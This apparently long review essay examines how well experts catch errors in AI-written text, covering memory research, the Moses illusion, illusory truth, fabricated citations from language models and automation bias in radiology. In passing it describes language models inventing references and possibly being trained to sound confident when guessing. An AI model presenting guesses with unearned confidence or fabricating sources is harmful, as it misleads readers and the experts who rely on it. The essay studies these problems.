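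Later results are mixed. Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) found the same pattern in dentistry, where experts made more accurate diagnoses than fifth-year students but recalled less. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998) repeated most of the original procedure with four cases and did not find the pattern, although diagnosis again improved with experience. In *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case*, Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005) found that instructions prompting a more detailed analysis increased experts' recall but did not change students' recall. Experts can evidently remember more details when they have a reason to attend to them.

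A doctor who remembers Monday's visit as "urinary symptoms, started on two drugs" could easily accept solifenacin in place of dutasteride, since both fit that summary. This is an inference, because the participants recalled the case and did not check a text for errors. A doctor who writes only "septic condition" might still recognise each symptom if she saw it, and would probably remember a patient she had examined better than one she had read about.

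Delay could make the problem worse. In an earlier study that Schmidt and Boshuizen cite, pediatric cardiologists initially remembered as much of two cases as students and junior doctors did, but significantly less after a week.

Only one of these studies reports false memories in qualified clinicians. Webb, in *Are Clinicians Better Than Lay Judges at Recalling Case Details?*, compared 41 board-certified psychologists with 156 undergraduates on three written cases. The psychologists recalled more overall than the undergraduates, but had more false memories of a complicated case whose details did not fit together. Nobody had suggested the false details to them, just as nobody had suggested the gun to the police officers. Webb attributes the psychologists' errors to their general knowledge of how cases usually look.

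### Training, stress, attention and routine

Training, stress, attention and routine occur together in professional work, and these studies only partly separate them.

The evidence on training is mostly about what people notice and expect, and does not show whether training changes how they respond to a false statement. To test this, researchers would have to put professionals and laypeople through the same event, then give half of each group the same false report and the other half an accurate or neutral one. Each group needs its own controls because the two may make different errors even without a false report. Nearly a fifth of the officers, for example, already mistakenly believed that the hostage-taker had pointed a gun, so their agreement with an AI-written police report containing the same error would not show that the report had misled them.

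People often attribute the soldiers' errors to stress. Loftus and colleagues cite the survival-school experiment as evidence that stress makes memory less accurate, but everyone in it went through the interrogation, so there was no calm group for comparison. Lack of sleep may also have contributed. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had gone without sleep before witnessing an event were more susceptible to misinformation about it.

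The hostage exercise did compare people under different levels of stress. The armed officers had higher heart rates than the observers, which statistically accounted for the officers reporting fewer correct details. But the officers also had to decide whether to shoot, which takes attention away from everything else. Attention can affect what people remember even when they are calm. In *How Malpractice and Error Cases Influence Information Recall in General Practice Residents*, trainee doctors who read a case that included a malpractice claim recalled about a third less of the clinical information than those who read a neutral version. They remembered the claim instead, and recalled the same amount in total.

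Routine is the least studied of the four, although it matters most for the doctor, whose visit on Monday was probably calm and resembled hundreds of others. The soldiers' reports of the missile attack suggest that having many similar experiences makes a false one easier to accept, but those experiences were frightening, and the researchers did not vary how many each soldier had.

We also don't know how much it helps that she chose the drug herself. The hostage exercise is the only study here that compared people who acted with people who watched, and acting did not clearly protect against the error about the gun. But only about 14 officers made that error, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

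## Do experts notice false statements and invented sources in their field?

The doctor has to remember the visit to catch the wrong drug in Monday's note. Other errors contradict facts she learned long ago. Suppose an AI system drafts a leaflet for her patient that answers the question "How many months does solifenacin take to shrink the prostate?" The doctor knows that dutasteride shrinks the prostate and solifenacin calms the bladder, but she might still check the number of months and overlook the wrong drug name.

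Psychologists have studied people's failure to notice false statements, but not with AI. Most participants were students or other laypeople, though one study tested graduate students on questions from their own fields. The evidence on invented references does involve AI and experts' work, but it consists of counts and individual cases, not memory experiments.

### The Moses illusion

When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. This failure to notice that a question's premise contradicts something one knows is called the Moses illusion.

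Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981, in experiments that *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* summarises. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Participants still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if they were valid, for example by saying "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they had the relevant knowledge. In a second experiment, people judged whether statements were true or false, and the wrong name came first, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark". The error rate fell to 26.5%, but both the task and the word order had changed, so it is unclear which change reduced the errors.

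Skipping the wrong word doesn't seem to explain why people miss errors. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) describe reading-time measurements in which people spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it.

Brashier and Marsh favour another explanation in *Judging Truth*, their review of research on how people decide what is true. Readers compare a sentence with what they know and accept it if the match is close enough. This usually works, because everyday speech is full of small slips that don't matter. It fails when the wrong word resembles the right one, as Moses resembles Noah. In the leaflet, solifenacin is a close match for dutasteride because doctors prescribe both for urinary symptoms in men. People also notice fewer errors in questions that are easy to read, so fluent AI prose might make errors harder to spot.

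The best evidence on experts comes from Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*. They asked graduate students in biology and history to look out for errors while answering questions from both fields. One question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?", although the forty-niners went to California for gold. The students counted as experts in their own field and laypeople in the other, so a general difference in intelligence or education is unlikely to explain the results.

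Students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. But they still missed some, even when the researchers printed the wrong words in bold and underlined them. An article in The Conversation by a researcher who studies such errors reports that some biology graduate students tried to answer the question "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?", though less often than the historians did.

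These students had surely seen the formula for water hundreds of times. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even very familiar knowledge doesn't always come to mind when a sentence contradicts it. The task may have made such lapses more likely, because the students had to find an answer as well as look for errors. A doctor who only has to approve a leaflet doesn't have to find an answer too, but she also has no bold type to show her where the error is.

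Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who overlooked an error sometimes used it to answer a later question. The article in The Conversation describes a similar result with false statements in stories. The researchers had tested beforehand which facts each participant knew, and people were equally likely to absorb a false statement whether or not it contradicted something they knew. The graduate students did better in their own subjects, which suggests that knowing a subject deeply offers more protection than knowing an isolated fact.

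Bottoms and colleagues also found that people caught errors more often when errors were common. If the same is true of AI text, readers will miss a larger share of the errors a more accurate system makes, but they could still miss fewer in total because there will be fewer errors.

### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Brashier and Marsh cite a summary of more than 50 studies that puts the effect at 0.39 to 0.49 standard deviations. One earlier exposure is enough, and the effect can last for months.

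Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that people rated false statements as truer if they had read them before, whether or not they knew the correct answer. Researchers had long assumed that knowing the answer would prevent this effect. Participants read false statements and later rated the truth of those statements and new ones. Some of the false statements contradicted well-known facts, such as "Newton proposed the theory of relativity", and others contradicted obscure ones. Finally, the researchers tested which facts each participant knew.

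Someone whose rating rises from "definitely false" to "probably false" shows the effect but still rejects the statement. The participants were not domain experts, since "knowledge" here meant knowing a particular fact.

Fazio and colleagues compared two accounts of how people make these judgments. In the first, people search their memory for the relevant fact and rely on ease only if they don't find it. In the second, ease comes first, and people search their memory only if the statement doesn't feel easy. Let *K* be the chance that a person retrieves the fact, *F* the chance that ease leads them to accept the statement, and *G* the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The chance of accepting a false statement is then:

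knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

ease first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

The table shows a hypothetical example in which *G* is 0.5 and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.2. The layperson retrieves the fact 10% of the time and the expert 90%.

| Chance of accepting a false statement | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, layperson | 49.5% | 54% |
| Knowledge first, expert | 5.5% | 6% |
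| Ease first, layperson | 50.5% | 56% |
| Ease first, expert | 14.5% | 24% |

If people check a statement against their knowledge before relying on how easy it is to process, repetition hardly affects experts. If they rely on ease first, repetition affects experts more than laypeople, because experts initially reject nearly all false statements and their accuracy can fall further. Under either account, experts still accept far fewer false statements than laypeople do.

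The 2015 data fitted the ease-first account better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. It shows that the original knowledge-first model could not produce unique estimates, and it revises the model to allow for false statements being harder to check against memory than true ones. In its reanalysis of seven data sets from six papers, the two accounts did about equally well.

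They then ran two experiments with 324 people in total. In the first, repetition increased acceptance of plausible false statements by about 0.25 standard deviations and of wildly implausible ones by about 0.17. In the second, each person read a helpful hint before some statements and an irrelevant fact before others. For example, the hint for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. The knowledge-first model fitted both experiments better. But although the hints made people much more accurate, they did not shrink the effect of repetition, so the second experiment supports the model less strongly than the model comparison suggests.

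Using knowledge when first reading a statement may matter as much as having it. Brashier and Marsh describe experiments in which some participants judged how true each statement was when they first read it, while others judged how interesting it was. Judging truth at the start eliminated the later effect of repetition, but only for people who knew the relevant fact. A doctor who reads an AI answer critically the first time may therefore be better protected than one who skims it, if she knows the subject.

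### Claiming to know things that do not exist

Experts can also think they know things that don't exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. In 2015 Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning reported that people who felt knowledgeable about a subject were more likely to claim they knew invented terms from it. The finance students who claimed familiarity with invented terms after an introductory course showed a similar pattern.

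Neither result shows that real experts overclaim more than other people. People who rate their own knowledge highly may not know more than others, and may be just as generous about individual terms. An invented term built from real technical words may also have an obvious meaning, so people who say they know it may only mean that they could explain it. Ticking a box in a questionnaire also has no consequences, whereas a scientist who vouches for a source risks their reputation.

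Even so, an invented reference has much in common with an invented term. Its parts are familiar, and only the combination is false.

### How invented references are put together

Language models can produce references to papers that nobody wrote. Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*. The reference attributes "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" to Schleider, Abel and Weisz, in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* for 2022. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have published with her. The volume number fits the year, and the page numbers fit the volume. The DOI, a code that identifies a publication, begins like those of real papers in the journal but doesn't lead to any publication.

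A psychologist who checked each part of the invented reference against what they know would find that every part matched. Knowing the field better might even make the reference more convincing, because an outsider would not know that the researchers it names work together on this topic. But a close colleague of theirs might know that they never wrote such a review.

In an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were invented, and 45% of the rest contained errors, so fewer than half were entirely correct. The share of invented references depends heavily on the topic and the system. *New sources of inaccuracy?* mentions a study in which only 0.6% of references were invented when researchers asked ChatGPT about scientific topics with broad consensus.

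Some references are harder to classify as real or invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes one with the title and venue of a real paper but the wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field. A reader who remembered the paper but not its authors would have had no reason to object.

A reference can also make a claim seem better supported even if no one reads the source. Brashier and Marsh list the presence of citations among the shortcuts people use to judge whether a text is credible. A false claim with an invented reference may therefore be more persuasive than the same claim without one.

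### A paper its author did not recognise

Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited his work. "I was very surprised to see that I couldn't recognize my own reference," he told Naddaf and Quill. The title resembled that of his 2021 preprint, a paper posted without formal publication. But the reference gave *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac suspected an AI fabrication and reported it on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers. In March the journal corrected the reference to cite his preprint.

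The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Brett Duane, one of its authors, told *Nature* that he and his co-authors had used ChatGPT to help find relevant references and had independently reviewed and verified them all. He said the reference to Cabanac's work was a corrupted citation that came from a language model's suggestion, that someone had inadvertently added it during drafting, and that it did not affect the paper's conclusions.

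Cabanac could rely on memory because he knows everything he has published, and few researchers would forget a paper in *Nature*. The dental researchers were experts in dental public health, but the reference was about spotting fabricated papers, so even perfect knowledge of their own field would not have exposed it.

Most reviewers fall between these two. Suppose a paper has 50 references, one of them invented, and a reviewer knows 30 of the 49 real ones. The invented title looks unfamiliar, but so do 19 real ones, so failing to recognise a title is poor evidence that the paper doesn't exist. The reviewer would have to look up all 20 unfamiliar references to be sure of finding the false one. If overclaiming makes the invented title feel familiar, the reviewer would miss it even then.

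Cabanac has received credit for an imaginary or altered paper, and so has Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch to track retracted research. The site's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) mentions that a reference list in a Springer Nature journal included an invented paper under Oransky's name.

### How many reach print

The largest audit is *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues that covers about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The researchers checked 97.1 million references. They classified 4,046 as invented, in 2,810 papers, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. They could not check about 28 million others, some of which may also be invented.

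Other researchers have used different methods and found higher rates, as the table shows.

| Papers | Published | Papers with an invented or untraceable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| Biomedical | 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Biomedical | First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |
| All subjects, five large publishers | 2025 | At least 65 of about 4,000 (1 in 62) |
| Three computer-science conferences | 2024 | About 0.3% (1 in 333) |
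| Three computer-science conferences | 2025 | 2.6% (1 in 38) |

The figure for five large publishers comes from an analysis by *Nature* and the company Grounded AI. The company's software ranked publications by risk, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found invalid references in 65, while the references in 22 turned out to be genuine and 13 cases remained unclear. The true number is probably higher because the journalists checked only those 100. If the same rate held across all scholarly publishing, more than 110,000 publications from 2025 would contain an invalid reference.

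*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three conferences on computational linguistics, the field that produced language models. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of these papers came from a single conference in 2025. Evidently, familiarity with language models did not keep these researchers from publishing the models' errors. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* found 3 invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

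*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a much higher estimate of about 147,000 invented references in 2025 across four large collections of papers. The estimate comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), which also tracked 2,241 biology preprints with suspicious references through to publication. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' invented references. Journals usually send papers to experts in the field before accepting them, so the experts may have been fooled.

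### Fooled, or never checked?

A published reference to an imaginary paper shows only that nobody stopped it. An author or reviewer may have read the reference and thought it looked right, or even thought they remembered the paper. Only these cases would be failures of an expert's memory or judgment. The expert may equally have skipped the reference list, as a busy reviewer easily might. Or the author may have checked a correct reference that an AI system later changed. Naddaf and Quill note that researchers who use a language model to format their references may not realise that it has reworded titles, altered DOIs or added new entries.

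The finished paper usually looks the same in all three cases. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the invented references in his audit "are likely honest mistakes by authors who used AI tools without verifying the output". He may well be right, but his audit examined reference lists, not how people wrote them. Duane's account of the dental paper suggests that the bad reference was included by accident, but Duane doesn't say whether anyone later read the reference and accepted it.

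Jeff Hancock, a well-known misinformation researcher, submitted a court declaration that contained AI-generated citations to articles that don't exist. Here too, the citations alone don't show whether he had read them and found them plausible. His knowledge of misinformation could have helped him notice the fabrications only if he had looked at the citations closely.

Either explanation is plausible for most of the affected papers, because 91% of those in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two false references. A reader who checked a few references at random would probably have found nothing wrong, and the experiments on the Moses illusion suggest that people are worse at catching errors when errors are rare. But Topaz also described a paper in which 18 of the 30 references appeared to be invented. An expert on the subject who read that list carefully would very likely have noticed something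 strange.

People who catch invented references seem to do so mostly by looking them up. Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, uses plagiarism software to flag references that only partly match published ones, then checks them by hand. In January 2026 she rejected about a quarter of roughly 100 submissions because of fake references. She told Naddaf and Quill that she had not made such checks before 2025. In another case, Retraction Watch reported that a librarian discovered that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery did not exist.

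Looking up a reference may become less reliable if invented papers spread. In a statement quoted by HealthDay, Topaz said that other papers already cite some of them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that invented references also have their own entries in bibliographic databases. An expert who finds such an entry may take it as proof that the paper exists. An expert who has seen the title in three reference lists may start to feel that they know the paper. Trying to open the paper itself would avoid both problems.

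Opening the paper is also the only way to catch a real source that doesn't support the claim. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. A librarian can confirm that a surgery paper exists, but recognizing that it doesn't show what the author says may take a surgeon's expertise.

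To find out how often experts are fooled, researchers would have to give them real and invented references from their own field and ask which ones they recognised, without letting them look anything up. They would also need to give the same list to laypeople and, as in the study of biologists and historians, to experts from another field. The counts of published references can't replace this experiment, because they don't record who read those references.

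## When does a confident AI make an expert doubt a correct memory?

An expert can notice that an AI text conflicts with their memory and still not know which is wrong. On Tuesday the doctor may remember that she prescribed dutasteride, see solifenacin in the note, and decide that she must be mistaken, because the program processed the whole conversation and the note contains no sign of uncertainty.

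We have found no experiment in which an AI system contradicted experts' correct memories of their own work. The closest evidence comes from psychology studies of people who doubted their memories and from studies in which radiologists received wrong advice that came, or appeared to come, from an AI system. The psychology studies did not involve AI, and most of their participants were students or other laypeople. The radiologists had specialist training, but they were judging images in front of them rather than recalling anything.

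### Doubting a memory that has not changed

Memory distrust is doubt about recollections that may be right, unlike a false memory, which is a wrong recollection that the person trusts. The idea comes from criminal cases in which suspects came to believe that they might have committed a crime. In *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate*, Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026) explain that some of these suspects had no memory of the time in question, for example because they had been drinking, while others remembered that they had not committed the crime but lost trust in that memory as the police questioned them. Psychologists call such extreme cases memory distrust syndrome. The doctor's doubt is far milder, and Gudjonsson and colleagues note that mild memory distrust is common in everyday life.

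People can distrust their memory because they think they forget things or because they think they remember things that never happened. Psychologists measure these worries with separate questionnaires. If an AI note lists a blood test that a doctor doesn't remember ordering, she only has to suppose that she forgot it to believe the note. If the note lists solifenacin but she remembers choosing dutasteride, she also has to suppose that her memory of choosing dutasteride is false. An invented addition may therefore be easier to accept than a substitution.

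An experiment without AI closely resembled reading a draft note. For *Memory distrust and acceptance of misinformation* (2010), Saskia van Bergen and colleagues showed 80 people from the general public a video of an armed robbery and asked them to describe it about half an hour later. Either one day or two weeks after that, the participants read their own statements, to which the researchers had added five false details. People who distrusted their memory accepted more of these details than people who trusted it, and the length of the delay did not change this.

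*Memory distrust and imagination inflation* reports that the distrustful participants scored about the same as the others on compliance and on a standard test of suggestibility, so they were not simply more compliant.

Gudjonsson and colleagues tested a larger group, 229 Italian-speaking adults, on their memory of a story, then asked leading questions about it. People who thought they were prone to false memories accepted more of the misleading suggestions and included more of them when they retold the story a week later. But people who distrusted their memory, for either reason, also recalled less of the story in the first place. Some of their distrust was therefore justified, and a poor memory could explain both the distrust and the errors.

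In *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether making people doubt their memory changes what they report. They showed 622 people 40 photographs and tested their memory the next day. They then gave some people false feedback that they often "remembered" pictures they had not seen, and others false feedback that they often forgot pictures they had seen. A third group got no feedback. On a second test, people in the first group required more familiarity before they said they had seen a picture, and people in the second group required less.

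But the feedback hardly changed how much people said they distrusted their memory. On a ten-point scale, the first group rated its risk of false remembering at 4.5, and the group without feedback rated it at 4.0. Zhang and colleagues therefore could not conclude that distrust had caused the shift. Participants could win a bonus for accuracy, so some may just have corrected for the error they had been told about.

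Either way, the result suggests a risk from AI notes that are usually right. An accurate AI scribe will often remind a doctor of things she has forgotten. If she learns from this that she forgets a lot, she may more readily accept details she doesn't remember, including invented ones.

Doubt would do less harm if it led people to check their memories. In *Preference for cheap and easy memory verification strategies*, participants proposed five ways to verify a memory and rated the cost and reliability of each. When choosing among them, those who distrusted their memory gave more weight to cost and less to reliability. The easiest check for the doctor is to reread the note, which gives her no new information.

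### False evidence and confident witnesses

The best-known experiment on false evidence made students doubt their memory of the previous minute, though it did not involve AI. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Kassin and Kiechel (1996) told 75 students to type on a computer without touching the ALT key. After a minute the computer appeared to crash, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. None of them had pressed it, and at first they denied doing so.

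The researchers varied the speed of the typing task. They also varied whether another person in the room, who was working with them, claimed to have seen the student hit the key. They then asked the student to sign a confession. Afterwards, someone waiting outside asked what had happened, and the researchers counted students who blamed themselves as believing that they were guilty. Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs (2003), in *Individual differences and false confessions*, list the results:

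| Typing speed | Witness | Signed a confession | Believed they were guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | No | 35% | 0% |
| Fast | No | 65% | 12% |
| Slow | Yes | 89% | 44% |
| Fast | Yes | 100% | 65% |

Many students signed without believing what they signed, as the doctor might if she approved the note to get on with her day. The witness and the speed of the task both had a large effect on signing and belief. Speed probably mattered because students who typed fast had a weaker sense of which keys they had pressed. Only 9% of all participants also made up details of how they had hit the key.

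Horselenberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 34 female psychology students. This time the experimenter herself claimed to have seen the student press the forbidden key. Anyone who signed the confession would lose 80% of her payment, but 82% still signed, and 42% said they were fully responsible. The share who supplied details rose to 58%, but the researchers had asked what *could* have happened, while Kassin and Kiechel had asked students to try to remember. Evidently, people invited to speculate can supply details they don't remember.

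These students had to remember that they had *not* done something, which leaves little to recall. The experiments are therefore more like the case of the invented blood test than the case of the wrong drug, where the doctor has a memory of choosing dutasteride to compare with the note.

Witnesses to the same event also influence each other's memories, which psychologists call memory conformity. After the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh was murdered in 2003, witnesses waited in a room together and talked about what they had seen, although the police had told them not to. Their description of the attacker influenced the early search but did not match the man cameras had recorded.

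In an experiment from the same year, Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed the two people in each pair different films of the same event, each with details missing from the other. Of those who discussed the event with their partner, 71% later reported at least one detail they could only have heard about. Some of them may have distrusted their own memory and relied on their partner's, while others may have mistaken what they heard for something they saw, without doubting their memory.

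Several findings on conformity are relevant to AI notes, though none of the experiments involved AI. When two people disagree, the less confident one usually gives way, and a language model's text reads like a confident partner's report whether or not it is correct. The first person to mention a detail is also less likely to change their account than the person who responds, and a draft note always comes first. People tend to accept details that add to their account more readily than details that contradict it, which fits the idea that an expert would accept an invented blood test more easily than a changed drug.

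People also defer to someone who seems to have had a better view. *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation* describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants that they had looked at a set of pictures for half as long as their partner, although both had looked for the same time. These participants included more of the partner's errors in their own accounts than people who thought they had looked for longer. A doctor has a similar reason to defer to an AI scribe that processed every word of the visit while she was examining the patient.

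### Memories people keep but no longer believe

People can stop believing a memory and still recall it vividly. The psychologist Jean Piaget remembered someone trying to kidnap him when he was two. At 15, he learned that his nanny had invented the story. He stopped believing it but could still picture the scene. Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory.

About one person in five, when asked, reports remembering an event they no longer believe happened, according to *On the Existence and Implications of Nonbelieved Memories*, a review by Otgaar, Mazzoni and Scoboria of research that did not involve AI. People most often stop believing a memory because someone tells them the event did not happen. They also stop when the event comes to seem implausible, or when they decide the memory came from somewhere else, such as a dream.

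The first researchers to produce nonbelieved memories on purpose did so with false memories. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) filmed 20 people copying simple actions, such as clapping or saluting, then doctored the video to show them performing two more. Participants rated their belief that they had performed the fake actions at 5.9 out of 8, and their memory of performing them at 5.8. A few hours later, the researchers told them the video had been doctored. Belief fell to 2.6, about the same as for actions that had never come up. Memory fell only to 3.7, well above the level for those other actions. Likewise, the doctor may still picture a conversation that never took place after a pharmacist convinces her that the AI note was wrong.

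The same team then tried to make people disbelieve something true. In *Disowned recollections*, Mazzoni, Clark and Nash (2014) had 24 people copy 28 actions and showed them a genuine video two days later. A few hours later, the researchers falsely told participants that two of the clips were faked and that they had never performed those actions. Participants became less sure they had performed them, but rated their memory of doing so about as highly as before.

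For those two actions, the share of ratings in which memory exceeded belief by at least two points on the eight-point scale rose from 2% to 29%. The increase for unchallenged actions, from 4% to 10%, was small enough to be chance. Participants also rated 25 qualities of their memories, such as visual detail and the feeling of reliving the moment. None of these distinguished the memories they still believed from those they no longer believed.

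This experiment is the best model of the doctor who remembers the right drug and abandons it. It also shows why examining the memory may not help her, since a correct memory she has stopped believing can feel as vivid as one she trusts. But the participants had good reason to give in, because the person who had run the session challenged their memories and offered a convincing explanation for why they would remember something that had not happened. The actions were also trivial. Mazzoni and colleagues expect it to be harder, but still possible, to make people doubt more memorable events.

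Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told participants that they had not performed certain actions. The participants had in fact performed some of these actions and falsely remembered performing the others. They often resisted the challenge, but most gave up at least one memory, and they stopped believing false memories more often than true ones.

A challenge can also weaken the memory itself. In *Manipulating Memory Associations Minimizes Avoidance Behavior*, participants learned which coloured circle went with which picture and then received false feedback about their answers. Their recollection of the pairs weakened at least as much as their belief in them. A pairing of a circle with a picture has much less detail than a memory of one's own action, which may explain the difference. If so, the doctor's memory of which drug she chose, among several similar choices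 that day, might be more like these pairings than like Piaget's memory of a kidnapping.

### Wrong AI advice to radiologists

The experiments described so far all tested laypeople and did not involve AI. The evidence on experts who receive wrong AI advice comes mostly from radiology, where researchers measure expertise by years or level of experience.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggestion from a pretend AI system that the radiologists believed was real. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which served as training, but the researchers had made them wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how many images the radiologists classified correctly.

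| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct about twice as often as the others, but still on fewer than half the images. As Diagnostic Imaging pointed out, the researchers did not test the radiologists without any advice. So we can't tell how much of the gap between the columns comes from the harm of bad advice and how much from the benefit of good advice.

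Another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans, once with an AI system and once without. On some scans, the system marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without the system, but in only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

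This suggests that enough experience can protect people completely from this kind of error, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings. The very experienced readers in the mammography study also did much worse when the advice was wrong. The two studies used different tasks and examined different kinds of error, and neither tested many people with long experience.

An AI system can also mislead experts without making them doubt a view they already hold. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the system failed to mark a cancer, the share of cancers that a typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%. They also spent less time looking at the cancers. Many of them probably looked less carefully because the system had found nothing, rather than seeing the cancer and then changing their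 minds.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and does not show how large or lasting the effects are.

A radiologist who sees an aneurysm because the computer marked one has made an error of judgement, not memory, and can look at the scan again. The studies show that some experts give up their own view, or never form one, when an AI system suggests another. The doctor might give up a memory in the same way. She might even do so more easily, because she can't look at Monday's visit again, but nobody has tested this.

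### When doubt is reasonable

Doctors should sometimes defer to the scribe, because an expert who never doubts their memory will reject correct text. Sánchez's review includes a randomised trial in which doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors who could not scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have benefited so little because some rejected the model's good answers and others did not ask it the right questions.

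A simple calculation shows when doubt makes sense. Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, such as whether the doctor prescribed dutasteride. Let *e* be the expert's accuracy on such questions and *a* the AI system's, and suppose that their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The expert is right and the system wrong with probability *e*(1 − *a*), and the reverse happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*). The chance that the expert is right, given that they disagree, is therefore:

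*e*(1 − *a*) / [*e*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *e*)]

The table shows this chance for an expert who is right 90% of the time.

| AI system's accuracy | Chance that the expert is right after a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 32% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% |

An expert whose memory is right 90% of the time can be right in only a third of the cases where a 95% accurate system contradicts them. The expert is no less reliable overall, but most of their correct memories never cause a disagreement, so errors make up a much larger share of the disputed cases than of all cases.

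The formula should use the system's accuracy on the kind of detail in dispute. Suppose an AI note-taker records 950 routine details with 99% accuracy and 50 easily confused drug names with 80% accuracy. It makes about 20 errors in 1,000 details, so its developer can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. If the doctor uses that figure when the note contradicts her about a drug, she will conclude that she has only a 16% chance of being right, when the true figure is 69%, and may abandon a memory she should have trusted.

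Her own accuracy varies too. Her memory may also be worse for drugs that are easy to confuse, and if it is right only 80% of the time, she and the system are equally likely to be right. Her memory may be much better for a choice she thought about for several minutes. If it is right 99% of the time, she would probably be right (84%) even against a system that is 95% accurate on such details.

The formula does not include the system's tone. Confident wording would be evidence only if the system were right more often when it sounded sure, and its training may have taught it to sound sure when it is guessing. The expert's own confidence is also an imperfect guide, because misleading information can weaken it even when the memory is correct, as the misleading chatbot did in the 180-person study.

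Real disagreements also break the formula's assumptions. With more than two possible answers, the doctor and the scribe can disagree and both be wrong, for example if she prescribed a third drug. Their errors may not be independent, because some visits are confusing for everyone. If they tend to go wrong on the same questions, the more accurate of the two is even more likely to be right when they disagree. If the expert is 90% accurate and the AI is 95% accurate, independent errors would make both wrong on 0.5% of questions. If both were wrong on 3%, the expert's chance of being right after a disagreement would fall from 32% to 22%.

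In one theoretical physics study, experts had good reason to doubt themselves. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave 50 unpublished research calculations to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got 49 of the final answers right. The researchers first marked several of these answers wrong because they differed from the human solutions, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

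A physicist who is right on 95% of such problems would be right in only about 28% of disagreements with a model that is right on 98%. The model's average applies here because the researchers measured it on the same kind of problem. The physicists could also check the model's answer by redoing the calculation, but a doctor can't redo Monday's conversation. She also can't infer from the model's record in physics how often a scribe confuses two drugs.

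### An AI system that confirms a mistake

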